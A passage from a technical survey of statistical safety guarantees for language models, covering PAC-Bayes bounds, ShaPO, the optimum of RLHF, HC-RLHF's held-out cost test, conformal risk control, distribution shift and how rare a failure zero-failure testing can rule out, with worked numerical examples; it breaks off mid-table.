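To lower the zero-failure bound to one in a million with the same divergence, the developer would need about 10 billion independent examples with no failures. A service that receives 4,000 harmful requests an hour would take about 285 years to collect that many. The square-root form would require about 5 quadrillion examples. Even with a divergence of zero, which means training has taught the model nothing, the zero-failure form would require about 11.5 million examples because of its logarithmic term.

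### Making the divergence small

A developer can reduce the divergence by choosing a prior that favours models with short descriptions. The divergence in nats is then roughly 0.69 times the size of the compressed weight update in bits, so 10,000 nats corresponds to a 1.8-kilobyte update. An uncompressed update to all 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. For an update that large, the zero-failure bound would require about 128 billion examples just to show that the model fails on at most half of new requests. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that PAC-Bayes bounds on model weights are often vacuous at the usual dataset sizes.

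Extreme compression can make generalization bounds informative. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained what they describe as the first such bounds for reinforcement learning on models with billions of parameters. They trained a teacher model in the ordinary way, then trained a student to imitate it using TinyLoRA, which can describe the whole weight update with as little as one number, and rounded the result. The student's update was on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. The bound still holds for the student because its complexity penalty depends only on the final model, not on the search that found it.

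They also had to account for the randomness in sampling tokens. They treat all the random numbers used in sampling as if they were drawn in advance, which makes the answer a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model. Their bound then covers both the choice of prompt and the draw of tokens, as the average claim requires. More samples per prompt help only a little, since going from one to infinitely many halves the margin at best. After that, only more prompts or a smaller update can reduce it.

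The bounds came within 6–11% of the measured accuracy on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. That is a good result for a mathematics tutor, but Zhu and colleagues did not test refusals, where a similar gap would allow several harmful answers per hundred harmful requests.

### Whether safety data meet the conditions

The bound assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution of prompts the model will face later. Safety datasets, like Larsen's benchmarks, often don't meet this condition, and developers may also generate many variants of each prompt. If the 100,000 examples are 1,000 requests with 100 paraphrases each, $n$ is closer to 1,000 and the zero-failure bound in the worked example rises to more than 99.99%. The prior is also easy to get wrong, because one centred on the reference model is valid only if that model has not already learned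 from the same examples. A public safety dataset may well be in its earlier training data.

Even if the conditions hold, the developer has proved only a claim about average behavior, which could also be true of the invented chatbot with nine weak spots.

More data also can't help when the right answer depends on something the prompt leaves out. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) derives PAC-Bayes bounds that separate the error that shrinks with more examples from the error that remains. One cause of the remaining error is that people with different needs can send the same text. A nurse and a poisoner might ask about a lethal dose in identical words, and no number of examples will teach the model to tell them apart from the text alone.

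### ShaPO: PAC-Bayes in safety tuning

*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses a PAC-Bayes argument to support a new training method, ShaPO, which looks for weights where the alignment loss is low and stays low if the weights change slightly. The method first trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to separate safe from unsafe answers, and uses it to pick the 1% of neurons most related to safety. At every fifth training step, it nudges those neurons' weights in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the correction for the nudged model, and applies that correction to the original weights.

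LLaMA-3-8B was trained on a safety dataset and tested on four other benchmarks. The table shows the average share of test prompts for which one of two automated judges labelled the model's answer unsafe.

| Training method | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| DPO | 28.78% |
| Dr.DPO (a variant that resists mislabelled data) | 3.72% |
| Dr.DPO with a reward model | 2.25% |
| ShaPO on top of both | 1.30% |

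Most of the improvement over DPO comes from the first two additions, but ShaPO removes about 40% of the unsafe answers that remain. When Yang and colleagues added the nudging to plain DPO, the rate of unsafe answers fell only from 28.78% to 26.31%.

Their theoretical bound has the form

$$L(\theta) \le \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \hat{L}(\theta + \epsilon) + K\rho_R + \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

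Here $L$ is the alignment loss on new data, $\hat{L}$ is the alignment loss on training data, and $\theta$ is the trained weights. The first term is the highest training loss that can result from a change $\epsilon$ of size up to $\rho$ to the safety-related weights. The second term allows for changes of size up to $\rho_R$ to the other weights, where $K$ limits how fast the loss can change.

The proof assumes that the alignment loss is locally convex (bowl-shaped) in the safety-related weights within the radius $\rho$. PAC-Bayes bounds the average loss of many slightly altered models, but the developer deploys only the model at their center. Convexity ensures that this model's loss is no higher than the average, so the bound covers it too. Without convexity, its loss can be higher than the average, and the bound no longer covers it.

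Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so this assumption of convexity needs evidence. Yang and colleagues measured the largest curvature of the loss, which fell from 14.95 with DPO to 6.25 with ShaPO. But convexity depends on the smallest curvature, which must not be negative. For example, the function $3u^2 - v^2$ has a largest curvature of 6 but is not convex, because it curves downwards in the $v$ direction. The measurement supports the claim that ShaPO finds flatter regions, but not that those regions are convex.

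The prior is probably a bigger problem. A PAC-Bayes prior has to be independent of the training data, but the proof's bell-shaped prior over the nudges is centred at the trained weights, which depend on that data. If the prior were centred at the reference model instead, the divergence would grow by the squared distance that training moved the weights, divided by twice the prior's variance. With a distance of 1 and a prior standard deviation of 0.01, this would add 5,000 nats.

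The other two assumptions are also hard to meet. The proof needs a loss between 0 and 1, but DPO's loss grows without limit as the model prefers the wrong answer more strongly. The proof also needs a $K$ small enough to be useful, but the network has billions of weights outside the safety-related set, and the allowance for them doesn't shrink with more data.

The final result gives only the rate at which the gap between training and new data shrinks, with unspecified constants, so nobody can calculate a certificate from it. It also concerns the alignment loss, not the share of harmful answers. It assumes that new data resemble the training data, whereas the four outside benchmarks are deliberately different. The argument gives a reason to expect flat regions to help, but the evidence that ShaPO makes models safer comes from the benchmark tests.

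### The best model that RLHF allows

For RLHF, it is possible to leave aside how well training works and ask what perfect training would produce. Written out for a single prompt, the penalised objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The reward $r(y)$ equals $\beta \ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so both sums fit under one logarithm:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

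The denominator looks like a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total $Z$ fixes this and gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $\beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training can't change the first term. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. Its probabilities are those of the reference model, each multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then normalised.

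With a finite reward, that multiplier is always positive. If all rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, no answer's probability can fall by more than a factor of $e^{2B/\beta}$. Perfect RLHF therefore lowers the probability of harmful answers that the reference model could give, but never to zero.

It can shrink them a great deal. For a harmful and a safe answer, $Z$ cancels and the odds become

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{harmful})}{\pi^*(\text{safe})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{harmful})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{safe})} \times e^{-(r_{\text{safe}} - r_{\text{harmful}})/\beta}$$

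Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a harmful or a safe answer, safe answers earn 1 more in reward, and $\beta = 0.1$. The odds of a harmful answer fall from 1 to 1 to $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. A service with 4,000 such requests an hour would then give one harmful answer every five and a half hours on average. With a reward gap of 1.45, the odds would be about 1 in 2 million, which would meet the target worked out earlier for one harmful answer per billion user-hours.

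These numbers are correct only if the reward gap holds for every harmful answer. Suppose 1% of the harmful answers are disguised well enough that the reward model scores them like safe ones. Under the formula, training leaves their odds against safe answers unchanged, so the total failure probability is about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 22,000. A smaller $\beta$ would not help, because it would boost the disguised answers as much as the safe ones. If the reward model scores a disguised answer 0.5 higher than a safe one, training multiplies its odds against the safe one by about 148.

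*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. The loss in true reward from an imperfect reward model depends on the exponential of the model's error divided by $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ can greatly magnify a modest error. The paper also shows that averaging many reward models reduces the loss, but only if their errors cancel out. Averaging doesn't help if all the models miss the same disguise.

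A reward model can fit its training data perfectly and still be badly wrong about refusals. If people compare refusals only with other refusals, and compliant answers only with other compliant answers, the data contains no information about how the two groups rank against each other. A model that scores every compliant answer 1 higher and every refusal 1 lower then fits the data just as well. In the example with even odds, this change turns a reward gap of 1 in favour of safe answers into a gap of 1 in favour of harmful ones, and perfect training makes harmful answers 22,000 times as likely as safe ones. Comparisons between the two groups would largely solve this particular problem.

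The formula also describes the optimum for each prompt separately, and the objective covers only the prompts in the training set, so neither determines what the model does with any other prompt. For those prompts, the developer must still rely on generalisation, with all the difficulties of the PAC-Bayes bound.

### The reward-KL frontier

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the same formula to work out how much average reward any training method can gain for a given divergence from the reference model. Plotted against each other, these limits form a curve called the reward-KL frontier. Points above the curve are impossible. Along it, the gain is exactly

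$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \beta\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)\right]$$

Earlier work gave only an upper limit on the gain, proportional to the square root of the first divergence. The gain can also be written using only the reference model's answers and their rewards, so a developer can estimate the frontier before training.

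They tested this on BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The reference model was Zephyr-7B, a small open model. They trained a second copy of it as the reward model, on pairs of answers that people had compared for safety. They drew 10,000 answers per prompt from the reference model to estimate the frontier. They then compared the frontier with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, and with best-of-N, which generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward.

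| Method | Largest gain in average reward |
|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 |

Best-of-N gets within 2% of the limit, while the two training algorithms reach about three quarters of it. This is evidence that current training falls well short of the optimum, so a developer can't assume that a trained model has the probabilities in the formula. The experiment used N as high as 10,000, so running best-of-N for every user would take a great deal of compute.

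None of these gains bounds refusal failures, because rare events barely change an average. In the example with even odds and a reward gap of 1, perfect training with $\beta = 0.2$ raises average reward by 0.493 and leaves a failure probability of about 1 in 150. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gain is 0.49995 and the failure probability is about 1 in 22,000. The second model fails about 147 times less often, but its gain is only 1.3% larger.

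The estimate of the frontier has a similar limitation. It reweights the 10,000 sampled answers, and a type of harmful answer that the reference model gives once in a million tries will usually not be among them. If the reward model scores that type of answer too highly, the estimated frontier will not show the error.

An average reward limits how often a model can give harmful answers if the reward has a known scale. For example, if no answer can score above 1 and every harmful answer scores 0 or less, an average of 0.99 means that at most 1% of answers are harmful. To use this limit, a developer would have to prove that the reward model never gives a harmful answer a positive score. To show a failure probability below one in a million, they would also have to prove that the average on new requests is above 0.999999.

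## Fine-tuning that must pass a held-out safety test

A developer can avoid most of the trouble with PAC-Bayes bounds by testing the finished model on held-out prompts, because the margin then doesn't depend on how many weights training changed. Some training methods include such a test and return no model if the candidate fails it. The main example for language models is HC-RLHF. Its theorem limits only the average score that a learned model of harm gives to the answers, and a chatbot can have a good average while giving some very harmful answers.

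### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, argued that the designer of a learning algorithm should carry the burden of preventing bad behaviour, because its users are often not experts in statistics. The user chooses a measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour, scaled so that anything above zero is unacceptable, and a tolerance $\delta$. The designer has to supply an algorithm $a$ that, given random data $D$, satisfies

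$$\Pr(g(a(D)) \le 0) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Such algorithms are called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The confidence level $1-\delta$ is taken over repeated draws of the data.

Seldonian algorithms have been tested on predicting university grades from nine entrance exams, using the records of 43,303 students. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions keep the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 of each other with about 95% probability. Another test involved adjusting insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often chose doses that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data.

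Thomas and colleagues say that their framework doesn't address behaviour that the user never thought to measure. This limitation matters more for a chatbot, which can produce any text, than for a program that chooses an insulin dose.

### How HC-RLHF works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. It builds on *Safe RLHF* (2023), the method used to train the Beaver models. Ordinary RLHF usually has one reward model, but *Safe RLHF* has a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. It maximises the average reward while trying to keep the average cost below a limit, but it has no step to establish whether the finished model meets that limit on new prompts.

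HC-RLHF adds that step:

1. The developer splits the prompts into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Training maximises reward under a pessimistic cost limit. The average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation has to stay below the limit $\tau$.
3. The trained model answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the developer computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost.
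4. If the bound is low enough, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The bound in step 3 comes from Student's t-test. For $m$ held-out answers with average cost $\bar{C}$ and standard deviation $s$, it is

$$U = \bar{C} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a number from a standard table, about 1.28 for $\delta = 0.1$ and a large sample. With 4,000 held-out prompts and a standard deviation of 5, the margin is 0.10. The margin in step 2 is much larger, about 2.5 for a batch of 128 answers with the same standard deviation. This extra caution makes the candidate likely to pass, but the theorem depends only on the held-out test.

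The theorem defines $g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - \tau$, where $C$ is the cost model's score, $x$ is a prompt from the prompt distribution and $y$ is an answer from the model with weights $\theta$. It assumes that the $m$ held-out estimates of $g$ are independent and come from the same normal distribution. Then, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr(g(\text{alg}(D)) \le 0) \ge 1 - \delta$$

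where alg is the whole procedure and "No Solution Found" counts as $g = 0$. The proof is short. The procedure returns an unsafe model only if the upper bound came out below the true average, and this happens with probability at most $\delta$.

As printed, the algorithm compares the bound on the raw cost with zero, so the proof works only for $\tau = 0$. With $\tau = -4$, a model with an average cost of $-2$ could pass the test while exceeding the limit. Subtracting $\tau$ from each cost before the test fixes this.

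The theorem limits the probability that the procedure returns an unsafe model, but the models it does return can be unsafe more often than that. Suppose that training always produces a slightly unsafe model. With $\delta = 0.1$, the test may pass up to 10% of these models. The theorem still holds, but every model that the procedure returns is unsafe. The limit also applies to only one attempt. A developer who retrains after each rejection and tests each new candidate on fresh prompts could have up to a 65% chance of passing an unsafe model within ten attempts.

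"No Solution Found" counts as safe because the procedure releases no model. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the developer might then go back to a base model, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover that model.

### What the experiments found

Chittepu and colleagues experimented on three small open models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They first fine-tuned each model on Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers. They trained the reward and cost models on the human comparisons that *Safe RLHF* had used. The baselines were the fine-tuned model and the same model after Safe RLHF.

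To check the theorem, they ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with $\tau = 0$ and $\delta = 0.1$, each time on 1,000 resampled training examples. It never returned an unsafe model, judging by the average cost on a large separate dataset. The runs weren't fully independent, since all the samples came from one dataset. If they had been, no failures in 30 would put the failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, barely enough to support the promised 10% limit. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment includes no case where the test stopped an unsafe model.

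The experiments on Llama-3.2-3B tested five limits, using 72,000 training examples and 4,000 held-out ones. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12, with one run per setting. HC-RLHF's stricter limit during training could explain this difference by itself, since the held-out test doesn't change the model.

They also asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to compare the answers of the two methods on 100 test prompts.

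| Model | Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

HC-RLHF does not seem to get its low cost scores by training models to refuse everything. Depending on the language model, the cost model rated about 97–99% of answers as safe and the other 1–3% as harmful, even though the trained models were well within the cost limit.

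### What an average cost can hide

Consider a model whose answers have a cost of +50 in 1% of cases and −1 in the other 99%. The average is

$$0.01 \times 50 + 0.99 \times (-1) = -0.49$$

The standard deviation is 5.1, so with 4,000 held-out prompts the upper bound is typically about −0.39, and this model would nearly always pass with $\tau = 0$. A stricter limit doesn't help if the safe answers also have lower costs. With safe answers at −13 instead of −1, the average is −12.37, which meets a limit of −12.

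A learned cost model may never give a score as high as +50. But if the maximum score is lower, a language model can give a larger share of harmful answers and still pass. For example, if refusals score −12 and harmful answers score +12, a language model that gives harmful answers 45% of the time has an average cost of −1.2 and passes.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated robots. On three navigation tasks, the worst 10% of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the safety budget. A robot can have such episodes and still stay within the budget on average. Stricter constraints did not fix this where hazards were dense. The worst episodes could be controlled in tasks where the robot could reliably be both safe and successful. A chatbot's situation may be closer to those tasks, because it can nearly always refuse.

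*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, a training method that looks beyond the average cost. RAD aims for stochastic dominance, which means that the new model is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. The −0.49 model fails this standard against a reference model whose answers all cost 0, because only the −0.49 model ever reaches +50. Dominance is hard to train for directly, so RAD ranks each model's costs from lowest to highest, compares them position by position, and adds up the improvements. Its constraint requires this total to be large enough, but positions where the new model is worse count as zero. The −0.49 model improves by 1 at 99% of positions, for a total of 0.99, and the jump to +50 subtracts nothing. The constraint therefore doesn't guarantee dominance, although RAD models were less harmful than Safe RLHF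 models in tests.

A simpler change is to set the cost to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The average cost is then the failure probability, so a held-out test gives the average claim directly. The developer still depends on the harm judge's labels and needs a great many prompts to rule out rare failures.

### Where zero falls on the cost scale

A limit of zero also has to mean something. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked one as more harmful. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, gives the probability that a person picks $y_+$ as the more harmful answer as

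$$\sigma\big(C(x,y_+) - C(x,y_-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the costs matters. Adding 1 to every cost leaves all these probabilities the same, so the new cost model fits the data exactly as well, but the average of −0.49 becomes +0.51 and the language model fails the test. The developer could even add a different constant for each prompt, since the data never compare answers to different prompts.

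Training produces some offset, but the comparisons don't determine which one. If the offset puts the average cost of the training answers near zero, a model can pass just by being less harmful than the average answer in the dataset.

Safe RLHF has a partial remedy, which *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes out. For each answer, the training loss includes an extra term

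$$-\log \sigma\big(s\,C(x,y)\big)$$

where $s$ is 1 if a person labelled the answer unsafe and −1 if safe. This pushes unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out of HC-RLHF and kept to the standard Bradley–Terry loss, so their theorem has a weaker connection to harm than it would have had with the older cost model.

However, the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that five answers to a prompt provide five labels but ten comparisons, and they give an example in which the comparisons push a safe answer's score above zero, into the unsafe range. They also report that Safe RLHF's cost model gave an unsafe score of 0.80 to a harmless reply about lock-picking that advised calling a locksmith.

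They instead use a classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels, which gives scores between 0 and 1, and report about 92% agreement with human judgements. They prove that, with a large enough penalty on violations, the best possible model exceeds the cost limit by at most a chosen $\epsilon$. This again limits an average, and it applies to the exact optimum rather than to the model that training finds. The classifier might be more useful inside HC-RLHF, where it would give the held-out test a scale with a fixed meaning.

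Another option is to subtract the cost of the reference model's answer to the same prompt from each cost, so that any constant added to both cancels. Thomas and colleagues did something similar for insulin, where $g$ measured the increase in harm over the existing treatment. A chatbot that passed would be no more harmful on average than the reference model, which is reassuring only if the reference model is fairly safe.

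### The t-test and Hoeffding's inequality

The theorem assumes normally distributed costs, but the costs of real answers are likely to be skewed, with many refusals and a few very harmful answers. Chittepu and colleagues rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of a large sample is approximately normal even if the individual values aren't. This is often reasonable with 4,000 prompts, but the approximation is poor when a rare, very high cost determines the average.

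As a contrived example, suppose that one answer in 4,000 has a cost of +50 and every other answer has a cost of −0.01. The true average is +0.0025, so the model is unsafe. But a random sample of 4,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones. In that case every cost is the same, so the standard deviation is zero and the upper bound is −0.01. The test therefore passes this unsafe model 37% of the time, although the theorem's stated limit is 10%.

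Hoeffding's inequality does not need normality. If every cost lies between $a$ and $b$, the upper bound is

$$\bar{C} + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With costs between −1 and 50, 4,000 prompts and $\delta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.87 instead of the t-test's 0.10. This is large enough to reject both the awkward model and the model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time, whose average cost is −0.49. But the second model is rejected only because the sample is small. With 25,000 prompts the margin falls to 0.35, and that model passes again because its average cost is far enough below zero.

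Hoeffding's inequality also requires costs with a known range, which Bradley–Terry costs don't have. The developer can cap the costs, but the certificate then covers only the capped costs, which give less weight to the worst answers. A classifier with scores between 0 and 1 avoids this problem, and its margin with 4,000 prompts would be 0.017.

### Conformal risk control

HC-RLHF accepts or rejects a finished model. Conformal methods use held-out data to adjust a setting of the system, such as the strictness of a filter, and leave the weights alone. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, give a clear statement of the basic method, conformal risk control. For each of $n$ calibration prompts, the developer measures a loss $L_i(\lambda)$ between 0 and $B$ that can only fall as the setting $\lambda$ becomes stricter. The developer then chooses the least strict setting with

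$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra $B$ is the worst-case loss on the next prompt. If the calibration prompts and the next prompt are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely, the expected loss on the next prompt is at most $\alpha$.

Suppose a filter blocks answers above some harm score, and the loss is 1 if a harmful answer gets through. With 999 calibration prompts and $\alpha = 0.01$, the developer can choose the least strict setting that lets through at most nine harmful answers.

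The 1% is an average over the next prompt and over the choice of calibration prompts. A developer typically has only one calibration set, and the filter's true failure rate depends on which one. In this example, if the filter lets through as many harmful answers as the rule allows and no scores tie, the true rate is above 1% for about 46% of calibration sets and above 1.6% for about 5%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 1%, the developer would have to choose a setting that lets through at most four harmful answers instead of nine.

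Overman and Bayati use the method to switch between a helpful model and a more cautious one. When the helpful model scores one option clearly above the rest, the system picks it. Otherwise, the cautious model chooses from a shortlist. The guarantee limits how much safety is lost on average by using the shortlist, as measured by the cautious model's own scores. The guarantee also requires a finite list of options, so it doesn't directly cover a chatbot that writes freely.

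### Bounding the worst share of prompts

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, bound the average harm over the worst cases instead of over all cases. Their system generates several answers to a prompt and keeps those whose machine-assigned harm score is below a cut-off. If none remain, it declines to answer. The developer calibrates the cut-off on prompts whose answers people have rated, scoring each prompt by the worst human rating among the answers kept.

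The bounded quantity is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, such as the average rating over the worst 10% of prompts. For the earlier model with an average cost of −0.49, the corresponding figure is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 50 + 0.09 \times (-1)}{0.1} = 4.1$$

so a limit of zero on the worst 10% would reject it. This improves on the plain average but can still leave room for serious failures. If ratings run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.15 on the worst 10% allows 1.5% of prompts to get answers with the maximum rating.

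The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data, the worst-case average is at most $\alpha$. It holds even if the machine scores agree poorly with people, though a poor scorer makes the system reject more answers. The main version is only approximately valid for a finite sample, with an error that vanishes as the sample grows. Chen and colleagues also give two versions that are exact for finite samples but more conservative.

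The experiment tested the method on 10,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, with 40 answers per prompt from Llama 2 7B. All three versions kept toxicity within the limits on held-out prompts. However, the toxicity classifier Detoxify replaced human raters, and deliberately biased copies of it supplied the machine scores. The experiment therefore supports the statistics but provides little evidence of how well the method would work with human judgements of dangerous advice.

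### Capping the difference from a safe model

Suppose a developer has a model with an acceptable failure rate and wants to release a more capable one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit how much more likely the new model can make any answer. If $\pi_0$ is the safe model and $\pi$ the new one, the system gives answer $y$ with probability proportional to

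$$\min\big(\pi(y \mid x),\; c\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $c$ is the cap. If the safe model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries and the new one gives it once in a hundred, a cap of 5 brings it down to about five in a million. The system does this by generating answers and randomly rejecting some of them, so it needs no retraining, but it does need both models' probabilities.

The developer calibrates the cap $c$ on recorded answers from the safe model. For each candidate cap, they weight every recorded answer by how much more or less likely the capped system would be to give it than the safe model, and add an allowance for the worst possible next answer. They start with small caps and stop before the weighted loss, including the allowance, exceeds $\alpha$. With 1,000 recorded answers, none of them harmful, and $\alpha = 0.01$, the allowance alone would limit the cap to roughly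 10.

The theorem bounds the expected loss by

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha, B - \alpha)\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen cap would change, relative to its size, if one calibration example changed. For losses between 0 and 1 and $\alpha = 0.01$, an instability of $\epsilon = 0.05$ raises the bound from 1% to about 6%. The promise is on average, like that of conformal risk control. It assumes that the safe model's true failure rate is at most $\alpha$, which the developer has to establish separately. It also assumes exact weights, and Prinster and colleagues approximate them because the exact ones take too long to compute.

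The experiments covered medical questions, the choice of training data, and artificial sequences modelled on proteins, but not refusals. In the sequence task, more than 80% of outputs broke the constraint without the cap. With the cap, the developer could limit that rate by choosing $\alpha$.

| Method | What the held-out data decide | What the method bounds | Type of promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC-RLHF | Whether to return the model | Mean output of a cost model | High confidence, if the sample average is normal |
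| Conformal risk control | How strict a setting to use | Expected loss on the next prompt | On average |
| Conformal tail risk control | The cut-off on a harm score | Average rating over the worst share of prompts | High confidence; exact for finite samples in the conservative versions |
| Conformal policy control | How far to let a new model depart from a safe one | Expected loss on the next answer | On average, plus a term for instability |

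### When the prompts change

All four methods assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts that the developer tested. Suppose the test prompts come from a distribution $P$ and the later ones from $Q$. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of prompts. For a loss between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L] \le \mathbb{E}_P[L] + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

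In the worst case, every prompt that has become more common has a loss of 1 and every prompt that has become rarer has a loss of 0. The total increase in probability of those more common prompts equals the total variation distance.

A real change could come close to this limit, as in the example of the chatbot with nine weak spots. When the news story raises the nine requests from 0.09% to 10% of harmful traffic, the total variation distance is 0.0991. The bound rises to 0.1001, just above the actual failure rate of 0.0991.

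For costs with a wider range, the distance must be multiplied by the width of the range. With costs between −1 and 50, a 1% shift in the prompts can add 0.51 to the average cost, enough to raise an average of −0.49 above zero. Tail averages are even more sensitive. For ratings between 0 and 1, a 1% shift can add up to 0.1 to the average over the worst 10%, because the entire shift may fall within that tenth.

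Developers rarely know the total variation distance. They can reweight the calibration data if they know how much more common each kind of prompt has become, and they can monitor incoming prompts for signs of change. Neither helps much against someone who invents a new way to ask. If an attacker sends only prompts that use a new jailbreak, and the developer's test prompts include no examples of it, the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Ordinary users may also rephrase a request after a refusal, so releasing a new model can itself change the prompts.

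### When the weights change

Further fine-tuning produces a new model, so a certificate from an earlier held-out test no longer applies, even if the fine-tuning had nothing to do with safety.

Even a small update may not preserve the certificate. By the same inequality, applied to the distribution of answers, the new failure probability on a prompt is at most the old one plus the total variation distance between the two models' answers. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. An update with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, which is tiny for a whole answer, could add 10 percentage points to the bound. Limiting the increase to 0.1 points would require a divergence of at most two millionths of a nat. Most updates probably raise the failure probability by far less than the bound allows, but the developer can't prove this from the divergence alone.

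Capping how much more likely each answer can become gives a better result. If no answer becomes more than $c$ times as likely, the failure probability can't grow by more than a factor of $c$. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such cap, and the KL penalty in RLHF doesn't impose one, because it limits an average over answers.

Fresh held-out prompts are the safest choice for re-testing, but a developer can reuse the old ones under certain conditions. Suppose they plan for at most ten versions, learn only whether each one passed, and stop at the first success. They can then divide the tolerance by ten and run each test with $\delta = 0.01$ to keep the total chance of passing an unsafe model below 10%. This raises the t-test's multiplier from 1.28 to 2.33, a fairly small increase. But if they read the answers that failed and train the next version to fix them, the prompts have become training data,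 and the next test needs new ones.

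## How rare a failure testing can rule out

When a harm judge labels each answer only as harmful or harmless, a held-out test amounts to counting failures. Even zero failures, the best possible result, only limits the failure probability to at most about three divided by the number of tests. To rule out failures as rare as one in a billion, a developer would need about three billion tests. Other methods can prove that a failure is possible or estimate how likely it is, but they usually can't prove an upper limit with far fewer tests.

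### A test with no failures

Suppose that a system has failure probability $p$, and that a tester runs $n$ independent trials, each with a newly drawn prompt and one answer. The chance that all $n$ answers are safe is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much weaker limit here because it doesn't account for how little the results vary when failures are rare. After 4,000 trials without a failure, its upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 1.9%, while the exact calculation gives 0.075%.

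| Limit to establish | Trials needed, with no failures | Average failures in a billion requests at that limit | Tries for an even chance of one failure |
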